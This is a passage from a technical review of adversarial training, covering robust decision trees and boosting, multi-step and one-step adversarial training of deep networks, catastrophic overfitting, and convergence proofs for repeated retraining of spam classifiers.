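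Biggio and Roli's 2018 judgement fits this method, since no theorem shows that the procedure converges or that its result is robust. In the only measurement, robustness to changes outside the training set got worse. Kantchelian and colleagues noted that they didn't know whether adversarial boosting would work on all datasets.

### Why the other distances got worse

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggested that boosting might be the cause. A neural network can adjust all of its parameters when it trains on new attacks, but boosting can only fit the next tree to them, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the final model.

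This can't be the whole explanation, because the early trees were also present when resistance to few-pixel changes improved. A later experiment suggests that the choice of attack also matters. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) repeated adversarial boosting on the same digits, but let the simulated attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. When they tested the trees against the same set of allowed changes, the share of test digits that an attacker could get misclassified fell from 89.6% to 15.1%. Their setup also differed in other ways, including the search method, but the result shows that adversarial boosting can protect against small changes to many pixels if it trains on them. It helped on seven of their eight datasets. On the eighth, which contains traffic signs, the error under attack rose from 6.0% to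 8.4%.

### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Chen and colleagues accounted for the attacker when choosing each split in a tree. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. In one of their examples with ten points, the best ordinary split classifies eight correctly, but every point is so close to the threshold that an attacker can push it across, so worst-case accuracy is zero. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but it still does so after any allowed attack.

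For a proposed split, only points within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can change sides. Ten such points can be arranged in 1,024 ways, and training has to consider many splits. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore checked only four arrangements: no points move, all the nearby points go left, all go right, or the nearby points on each side switch sides. They scored the split by the worst of the four.

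That is an approximation, and it can underestimate the attacker. Suppose three points of class A are safely to the left of the threshold and three of class B are safely to the right. Each side also has one point of each class close to the threshold. If each side predicts its majority class, all four arrangements give two errors. An attacker who moves both nearby A points to the right and both nearby B points to the left causes four errors.

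The method nevertheless worked well on the 2s and 6s. Using Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on 100 digits, Chen and colleagues found that the smallest per-pixel change that fooled the model averaged 0.064 for ordinary boosted trees and 0.315 for theirs, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Robustness also rose for total change and straight-line distance, the measures on which adversarial boosting had reduced it. On other datasets, robustness improved less and accuracy fell more. On cod-rna, a biological dataset, the average change needed to fool the model rose from 0.034 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

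### Training on a bound

Andriushchenko and Hein replaced the approximation with calculations that never underestimate the damage an attacker can do. For stumps, which are trees with a single question, they could compute the worst case exactly. Each stump depends on only one feature, so the attacker's problem splits into a separate one for each feature, as it does for a linear classifier.

Two stumps both use a feature with the value 0.5, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. The first adds 2 to the score of the correct class, but subtracts 1 instead if the feature is below 0.45. The second also adds 2, but subtracts 1 instead if the feature is above 0.55. The original score is 4. Since the feature can't be both below 0.45 and above 0.55, the worst possible score is 1, which is still positive, so the input is safe.

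Larger trees combine several features, so this separation no longer works. For these trees, Andriushchenko and Hein let the attacker choose the worst reachable leaf in each tree independently, even if no single input reaches all those leaves. In the example, this gives −1 for each tree and a total of −2, so the method fails to certify an input that is safe. But it never underestimates the damage, so an input is certified whenever the total stays positive.

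Training adds trees that reduce this upper bound on the loss, and removes any branches of a new tree that don't help. Every new tree is guaranteed to lower the bound on the training data. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the bound must eventually level off. Adversarial boosting lacks this form of convergence, although convergence doesn't mean the ensemble is the best possible.

The table compares boosted trees of depth 4 on the 2s and 6s when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein computed the errors under attack with a version of the exact program from 2016.

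| Training method | Estimate of the damage used in training | Error without attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | None | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial boosting | Lower bound, from a random search | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Approximation at each split | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | Upper bound for the whole ensemble | 0.7% | 3.8% |

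The quick bound alone showed that the last figure was at most 4.1%, so it certified nearly every digit that was safe. Stumps trained on their exact worst case had an error of 9.2% under attack, which made them less robust than the trees, a richer model trained on a slightly pessimistic estimate.

The thresholds help explain the differences. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can't move them across a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Training on the bound put almost all thresholds in that range. Ordinary and adversarial boosting put many thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can move a pixel across.

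Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that adversarial training should not be used for boosted trees, because a tight upper bound is available and minimising it is better than minimising the lower bound that adversarial training uses. For neural networks, adversarial training has usually worked better than minimising an upper bound. The boosted trees had limited success on harder images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they misclassified 58.5% of the photographs before any attack and 74.7% after the worst one.

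### The exact worst case for a single tree

Other researchers improved how the attack is calculated at each split. *Treant* (2019) chooses splits to minimise the loss under attack. GROOT, introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes how thoroughly an attacker could mix the classes on the two sides of a split in the worst case. Both methods choose splits greedily, so the best choice at one split may lead to a worse tree overall.

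Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, solved the whole min-max problem for one tree. An attacker can move a training example only to leaves within reach, so the example counts as an error if any of those leaves gives the wrong label. This turns the inner maximum into a set of logical conditions, and a solver can choose all the tree's questions and labels in a single minimisation. If the solver finishes, it has found a tree with the fewest worst-case errors on the training data for its depth.

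No other method for trees offers as strong a training guarantee, but the solver could prove optimality only for small trees. Vos and Verwer obtained proofs on six datasets for trees of depth 2, which have at most three splits. Their results also gave some support to the greedy methods, which came close to the optimum in the experiments but have no proven limit on how far they may fall short of it.

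If an attacker can move two examples with different labels to the same point, no classifier can label both correctly there. Vos and Verwer paired up as many such examples as possible, using each only once. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one example in each pair wrong, so the number of pairs sets an upper limit on robust accuracy on those data.

In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) used the number of worst-case errors instead of a smoother loss. Their tree-building method compromises between optimising each split and optimising the whole tree. They also analysed how the training error of a boosted version converges, and reported results that matched or beat those of other provably robust methods in less time.

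### Recent comparisons

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared several of these methods on six datasets, including fraud and malware data. They tuned every method for accuracy both with and without an attack, and checked the results with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program. GROOT forests and Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps were the most robust overall, and forests built with Chen and colleagues' splitting rule were close behind.

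On the fraud data, with a budget of about 0.00015, robust accuracy was 10% for an ordinary forest, 76% for a GROOT forest and 78% for the boosted stumps. GROOT took 2.5 seconds to train and the stumps took 47 minutes. Gerlach and colleagues warned that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the more common class, since an attacker can't fool a classifier that ignores its input. The stumps had the same accuracy with and without the attack, as such a classifier would, so the 78% may be partly due to this effect.

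Gerlach and colleagues' results for the boosted version of Chen and colleagues' method were less convincing than those from 2019. They concluded that it brought no improvement and could not explain why. Their figures are slightly more favorable than that conclusion. Robust accuracy on the fraud data was 41%, against 3% for ordinary boosting, but on the malware data the difference was one percentage point.

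Verifying the robustness of GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and verification time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) makes verification faster by restricting the ensemble. Broadly, different trees must keep their thresholds on a shared feature far apart, which prevents conflicts like the one between the two stumps above. Exact checks then take polynomial time, with a limited loss of accuracy. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosting, with exact checks up to 100 times faster than existing methods when the attacker can change every feature by up to a fixed amount.

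The simpler method of adding attacks to the training data is still in use. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of security classifiers, used a random search to attack the training data, enlarged the training set by 25% with the results, and retrained random forests and boosted trees. In one test, the retrained model kept 32% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.167, where the original had collapsed, but only 7% at the full budget of 0.3. This method minimises the loss on a sample of attacks and does not bound the worst case. It also computes the attacks once, before retraining, whereas adversarial boosting generated new ones for every tree.

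The same study contains a clear case of gradient masking. One of its attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the input, which usually leave a tree's output unchanged. Accuracy under ZOO fell from 97.7% to 92.8% after retraining, even though the retrained model resisted the random search better.

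## Adversarial training of deep networks

Unlike a tree ensemble, a neural network has a useful gradient, from which an attacker can usually work out how to change each pixel. Training against such attacks is difficult mainly because a strong attack takes many gradient computations and must be run on every image used in training. Early versions of the method saved time by using weak attacks, and some of the resulting networks only appeared robust.

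### The first simulated attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. An exact search was too hard, so they minimised a combination of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the balance between the two to keep the change small, but set no limit on its size in advance. In a small network that classified all its MNIST training digits correctly, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise did far less harm. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, the network still classified half of them correctly.

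They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on such examples, mixing a pool of them into the training set and continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with only a penalty on large weights. The error improved only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and used them to train the layers above. They measured error on unaltered digits because they aimed to improve ordinary accuracy.

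Each of those attacks was an optimisation problem in its own right. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method finds the worst attack if the loss is linear in the input, as in the two-coordinate classifier. For a deep network it is an approximation that requires one gradient computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked image, computing each attack against the current network. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits and the adversarially trained one 17.9%. Error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. Training on random noise of the same size left the error under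 attack between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the harmful direction.

In their tests, adversarial examples computed on the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has to use a substitute.

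### ImageNet and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step training to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each attacked image a weight of 0.3 in the loss, so these images made up about 23% of the total weight. Because networks trained with a fixed budget resisted only attacks of that size, they drew a new budget for each image, up to 16 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

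Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under one-step attacks but barely improved it under multi-step attacks. At a budget of 16, it raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% under a one-step attack, but only from 0.7% to 1.5% under a multi-step attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but gained no robustness and lost accuracy on unaltered images. They suggested that gaining robustness this way might need much larger networks.

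Some of their networks were more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones because of what they named label leaking. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. For example, if the attack nearly always brightens one corner of a cat picture and darkens the same corner of a dog picture, a network can learn to recognise cats by the bright corner, which helps only with attacked images.

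Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, so Kurakin and colleagues' main experiments used a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network rates least likely. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to recognise. But preventing label leaking did not solve the larger problem, since the network that scored 1.5% had been trained on the attack that doesn't use the correct label.

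### How a single step can lower the loss

A one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original input and moves to the edge of the perturbation set as if the slope were constant. Suppose an input has one coordinate, which the attacker can change by any $d$ between −1 and 1, and the change adds $4d-5d^2$ to the loss. The slope at $d=0$ is 4, so the attack moves as far as it can in the positive direction, to $d=1$. The loss there has changed by $4-5=-1$, so the attack has made the input easier to classify.

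An attack that takes steps of 0.1 does better because the slope, $4-10d$, stays positive at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and reaches zero at 0.4, where the attack stops. This raises the loss by $1.6-0.8=0.8$, the largest increase possible. A network trained only on the point $d=1$ gets no training signal from the increased loss at 0.4.

Training can create curves of this kind. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a network can reach a low loss against a one-step attack in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change does much damage, or it can bend the loss near each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and the one-step objective does nothing to discourage it. They compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without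 doing what its designer wanted.

They tested this on Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger in the trained network than in the ordinary one, so they hadn't vanished, but they predicted the loss poorly further from the input.

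If a network's gradients are misleading, an attacker can compute the attack on another network instead. At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack computed on the adversarially trained network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while attacks computed on undefended networks gave between 35% and 36%. For the ordinary network, the direct attack was stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with at most 44% for attacks computed on other networks. Adding a small random change to the image before computing the gradient also made the one-step attack stronger, because it moved the starting point away from the region around the image where the gradients are misleading.

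Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It adds attacks computed on other networks that stay fixed during training, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing the shape of its own loss. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under future attacks of this kind, provided these aren't much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who has the network's parameters.

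### Training with a multi-step attack

Mądry and colleagues continued to attack the current network during training, but used a stronger attack. For CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8, both measured on the 0-to-255 scale.

1. Take a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$.
2. For each image, pick a random starting change $\delta_i^0$ with every entry between −8 and 8.
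3. With the parameters $\theta$ held fixed, repeat seven times:
$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_S\left(\delta_i^t+2\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i^t,\ y_i)\right)\right),$$
where $\Pi_S$ cuts every entry back to the range from −8 to 8.
4. Update the parameters using the attacked images, with learning rate $\eta$:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i^7,\ y_i).$$
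5. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

A pixel with an original value of 100 might start the attack at 103. If brightening it raises the loss, the attack moves it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, which is past the limit, so the attack cuts it back to 108. By then the other pixels have moved too, and the slope for this one may have changed sign, in which case the attack lowers it to 106, a correction that a one-step attack can't make.

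An attack that takes small steps can still miss the highest loss. Suppose the loss rises from 0 at $d=0$ to a peak of 0.5 at $d=0.3$ and falls after that. In the other direction, it falls to its lowest point at $d=-0.2$, then climbs to a peak of 1.5 at $d=-0.8$. An attack that starts at zero moves right and stays at the lower peak. It finds the higher one only if it starts to the left of $d=-0.2$, which a random start does 40% of the time. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each training step, reasoning that the image would get a new one the next time it was used.

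The MNIST experiments used a perturbation budget of 0.3 and an attack with 40 steps of size 0.01. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under the one-step attack. Its accuracy was 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training and 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

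Unlike Kurakin and colleagues' network, these networks resisted attacks much stronger than the one-step kind. In their timeline of the field, Biggio and Roli call this the first successful use of adversarial training to generalise across many attack algorithms. But robust accuracy dropped each time the tests used more steps or more starts, so the last figure in each series is only the lowest found by then. The MNIST result may be weak evidence about other images, because Tramèr and colleagues observed that rounding every pixel to black or white makes an MNIST classifier about as robust without any adversarial training.

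The success of adversarial training also depended on network size. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn the task from unaltered images. The loss under attack fell as the networks grew. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to recognise those attacks but had no resistance to the multi-step one. With a small budget, the loss was often close enough to linear for one-step training to work.

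### TRADES

Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points. In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed TRADES, a method that lets the designer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. It is based on splitting the error under attack into two parts, the inputs the network already gets wrong and the inputs it gets right but for which an allowed change can flip the answer. For Mądry and colleagues' network under the 20-step attack, the total error of 54.2% consists of 12.7% of the first kind and 41.5% of the second.

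TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\right)\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such sets differ. The ordinary loss rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The other term penalises any change in these probabilities under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct. A larger $\beta$ gives this penalty more weight.

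Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the worst attack lowers it to 0.6. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11, and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.23. Weighting the divergence by $\beta=1$ gives a total of 0.33, and $\beta=6$ gives 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence. Mądry and colleagues' method uses only the loss on the attacked image, $-\ln 0.6$ or about 0.51, and has no setting for the balance between accuracy and stability.

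Zhang and colleagues derived this objective from an upper bound on the error under attack. For a deep network, however, TRADES uses a multi-step search for the inner maximum, as Mądry and colleagues did. The search may miss the true maximum, so the value that training minimises may be too low. Stability alone does not make a network useful, because a network that ignores its input has a divergence of zero. Only the ordinary loss stops training from producing such a network.

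### What the extra steps cost

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with a seven-step attack therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with the 40-step attack on MNIST takes about 41 times as much. A one-step attack only doubles the computation, which is why researchers kept returning to it.

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids some of the repetition. It trains on each batch several times in a row, updating both the attack and the parameters each time, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times. Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free* (2020), noted that this still took more than 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours, respectively, for ordinary training.

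Researchers suspected that "free" training worked mainly because its attacks didn't start from the unaltered image. According to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), they tested this by adding a random start to the one-step attack and found robustness comparable to that of multi-step training, even against strong attacks.

The curve $4d-5d^2$ shows why a random start might help. A step of size 1 from $d=0$ ends at 1 and lowers the loss. The same step from −0.6 ends at 0.4, where the loss is highest. Any start between −1 and −0.2, which is 40% of the range, leads to a higher loss than at $d=0$. Training therefore includes some harmful changes, and the network can't get a low loss just by bending the curve at one predictable point.

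### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also described catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, a network can suddenly lose nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Random starts make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded catastrophic overfitting in detail on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Plain one-step training broke down around the twentieth of 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Within one epoch, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network at short intervals, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under the 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images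 rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and 10-step attacks fell from 0.82 to zero.

The one-step attack no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones. Testing with a slightly stronger, three-step attack would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% as the network lost its real robustness.

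The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports an earlier sign. Shortly before the collapse, a few of the one-step attacks begin to lower the loss on their training images, as the full step to $d=1$ does.

Pan argues that nothing in the training loss pushes the network back toward robust weights. Pan compared each network with a running average of its own recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and tested networks with weights in between. Between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training had drifted into a region where its simulated attacker no longer worked, without finding a better solution as measured by the loss. Pan acknowledges that the argument about why the drift continues is informal, but the measurements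 are clear evidence that a network can lose all its robustness while its training loss stays steady.

### Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have proposed many fixes, which *SORA* (2026) groups by approach. Some add random noise to the attack, some adapt the step size during training, and some penalize the behaviour that precedes a collapse. The 2025 thesis uses a penalty that discourages attacks from lowering the loss. Other methods start each attack from a change that worked on the same image earlier in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the distance measure used in the one-step attack to the gradients observed during training, which takes 1.02 times the computation of plain one-step training. Its title describes the solution as "noiseless", but its best benchmark result, 49.62% on CIFAR-10, also used a noisy start and a term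 that keeps the network's outputs consistent.

Pan's own remedy adds a safeguard to a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images, an idea close to TRADES. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under a 10-step attack on images held out from training. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value, the weights are replaced with their running average. In runs that did not collapse, accuracy never dropped more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered the reset in time to prevent a collapse, and the network finished with a robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.9%.

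The table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder collections with 100 and 200 classes. All the results except those for Pan's method come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) by Pan and Xin Yao. They compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network designs and training settings, with no extra data.

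| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| "Free" | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| One-step | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| One-step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| One-step, penalty on attacks that lower the loss | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| LIET, a one-step method from 2025 | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
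| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

The benchmark uses the network saved at the epoch with the best held-out robustness, which is usually before the collapse, so plain one-step training scores well above zero. Remedies that work on one dataset can fail on another. The penalty on attacks that lower the loss did well on CIFAR-10, but its results on Tiny-ImageNet varied widely between runs. Results with random starts on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

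The best one-step methods now match multi-step training with averaged weights and take less time. A run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong competitors. Pan also co-designed LIET, so the leading method, one of its main rivals and the benchmark share an author. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

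The evidence for resets is limited. On CIFAR-10, Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them, but Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On the other two datasets no reset was triggered, so the gains there came from the underlying training loss. Resets also failed with plain one-step training, because its averaged weights deteriorate too. In one further run, robustness collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images that the safeguard monitored. None of the remedies has been proven to rule out collapse.

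### Differences from the 2004 filter

Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game is the part of the 2004 work closest to the training of deep networks. The simulated spammer in that game attacked a copy of the filter once per round. In adversarial training of a deep network, the attacks usually target the network itself and are computed for every batch. Kurakin and colleagues ran about 150,000 training steps on 50 machines, with 16 attacked images per machine at each step, for a total of more than 100 million attacks.

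Deep-network training also keeps the correct label on every attacked image, whereas the repeated game used the filter's own decisions as labels.

Szegedy and colleagues kept old adversarial examples in a pool and replaced only some of them at a time. Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry and their colleagues discarded each attack after using it, much as the 2004 procedure discarded the previous round's spam. But each batch changes a network's parameters only slightly, so earlier attacks can still influence the network after their images are gone. That may be why Mądry and colleagues saw the loss under attack fall steadily during training, with no sign of the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found. That influence can still be lost, as in Pan's experiments, where plain one-step training built up robustness over about 20 epochs and lost it in 75 batches.

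## Proofs about repeated retraining: when it stops and when it cycles

The repeated spam game of 2004 discarded each round's attacks and never settled. What can be proved about retraining depends heavily on whether the procedure keeps old attacks. If it keeps all of them, it stops under fairly mild conditions, and the final training loss then limits the damage the simulated attacker can do. Refitting the model to only the newest attacks can cycle forever, even when the model is linear and the simulated attacker always finds the worst attack.

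### Keeping every attack

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a retraining algorithm, RAD, that works with any classifier and any simulated attacker. As in the 2004 game, the attacker alters only malicious examples, such as spam. For each one, the simulated attacker uses the current classifier to produce the version a real attacker would send, which may be the original.

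1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. Compute the attack on each malicious example against the current classifier.
3. Add every attack that the training set doesn't already contain, with the label "malicious".
4. If step 3 added anything, retrain on the enlarged set and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Unlike in the 2004 game, spam containing "grammar" from one round stays in the training set when the spammer switches to "conference", so the next filter can learn not to count either word as evidence of legitimate mail.

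Every round except the last adds at least one new example. With $B$ malicious examples and at most $K$ possible disguises for each, the algorithm must therefore stop within $BK+1$ rounds. This limit is not very practical. For 500 spam messages and a vocabulary of only 20 words, each present or absent, it is about 524 million rounds. In the experiments, runs that met the stopping condition took 5 to 20 rounds.

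If features can take any value in a range, as pixel brightness can, there are infinitely many possible attacks. Each round might then produce an attack slightly different from all the earlier ones, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to stop. Li and colleagues mention that it could instead be stopped after a fixed number of rounds or once the parameters barely change, but their proof covers neither rule.

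### Why the final training loss is a bound

Let $\theta$ be the parameters when the algorithm stops, $A(\theta,x_i)$ the attack on malicious example $x_i$, and $N_i$ the set of attacks collected for that example. Leaving the labels out of the notation, the final training loss is

$$T(\theta)=\sum_{\text{legitimate}}L(\theta,x_i)+\sum_{\text{malicious}}\Big[L(\theta,x_i)+\sum_{x'\in N_i}L(\theta,x')\Big]+R(\theta),$$

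where $R$ is a penalty on large weights. (If an attack is identical to the original example, it counts once.) The loss that matters to the designer is the one after the attacker has responded to this classifier:

$$T_A(\theta)=\sum_{\text{legitimate}}L(\theta,x_i)+\sum_{\text{malicious}}L(\theta,A(\theta,x_i))+R(\theta).$$

The algorithm stopped because step 3 found nothing new. The attack $A(\theta,x_i)$ on each malicious example was therefore already in the training set, and every term of $T_A(\theta)$ also appears in $T(\theta)$. The remaining terms of $T(\theta)$ are losses on the originals and on older attacks. None of them is negative, so removing them can't raise the total, and

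$$T_A(\theta)\le T(\theta).$$

In Li and colleagues' version of the result, the lowest loss that any parameters could achieve under attack is at most the final training loss. This follows from the inequality for the final classifier, since the lowest achievable loss can't exceed $T_A(\theta)$. The inequality for the final classifier is more useful to a designer, and it holds even if training did not find the best parameters for the enlarged set.

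Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\cdot\text{score})$, which is at least 1 for any misclassified example. If the final training loss is 12, at most 12 of the malicious training messages can get past the filter when the simulated attacker disguises them. This guarantee covers only the training messages and only the simulated attacker.

### Where the bound fails

Old attacks accumulate, so after several rounds malicious examples may far outnumber legitimate ones. Deleting some attacks or giving each one less weight would reduce the imbalance, but Li and colleagues point out that this loses the guarantee. Suppose a message and its four collected attacks have losses of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, where the last is from the attack on the current classifier. The sum, 2.0, is above 1.6, as the proof requires, but the average is only 0.4, which would make the message look safe.

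Keeping the sum means that the bound counts attacks the attacker no longer uses, so it can be much higher than the real loss under attack. Training may also reduce the sum by lowering the loss on old attacks while raising it on the current one.

The proof also assumes that the simulated attacker returns a single answer. If two disguises are equally good for the spammer, the filter may be trained on one while the spammer sends the other, and the filter's loss could be higher on the one the spammer sends.

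The most serious limitation is that a real attacker may find better disguises than the simulated attacker's in the training set, and can then cause more damage than the bound allows. Li and colleagues modelled an attacker who minimises the sum of the classifier's score and a penalty for the changes, and who sends the original if no worthwhile disguise gets through. When the score is a convex function of continuous features, as it is for a linear classifier, a solver can find the best disguise exactly. For other classifiers, they used a greedy search that improves one randomly chosen feature at a time, and repeated it from several random starting points.

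They also proved a version of the bound that allows for failed searches. If the search misses the best disguise with probability $p_L$, then with probability at least $1-p$ the bound on the number of errors needs to rise by no more than

$$Bp_L+\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{(\ln p)^2-8Bp_L\ln p}-\ln p\right).$$

With 1,000 malicious examples, a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, this correction adds about 19 errors. The failure rate comes from experiments, not a proof, and it fell quickly as the number of starting points rose. The correction covers only how well the search solves the modelled attacker's problem, so it does not account for a spammer with a different goal.

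In a longer treatment, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), Li and Vorobeychik note that finding the best attack on a linear filter with binary features can be NP-hard, as it was for the 2004 spam filter. Binary features ensure that the algorithm stops, but the guarantee also depends on computing the best attack, which is easier with continuous features.

They also say that the usual training of neural networks, which alternates between computing attacks and taking gradient steps, loses the guarantee, especially when attacked images replace the originals, as in the work of Kurakin and colleagues. The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial boosting either, because Kantchelian and colleagues replaced the attacked digits in every round. Biggio and Roli's verdict of "no formal guarantees", written two years after the RAD paper, was too strong for repeated retraining in general,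 but it was right about the methods they named, because none of them kept every attack.

### Tests on email and digits

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with an exact method that directly minimises the loss under attack. They used Enron emails reduced to 30 binary features, because the exact method could not handle many more. RAD was nearly as robust as the exact method and much faster. An ordinary support vector machine was far easier to evade.

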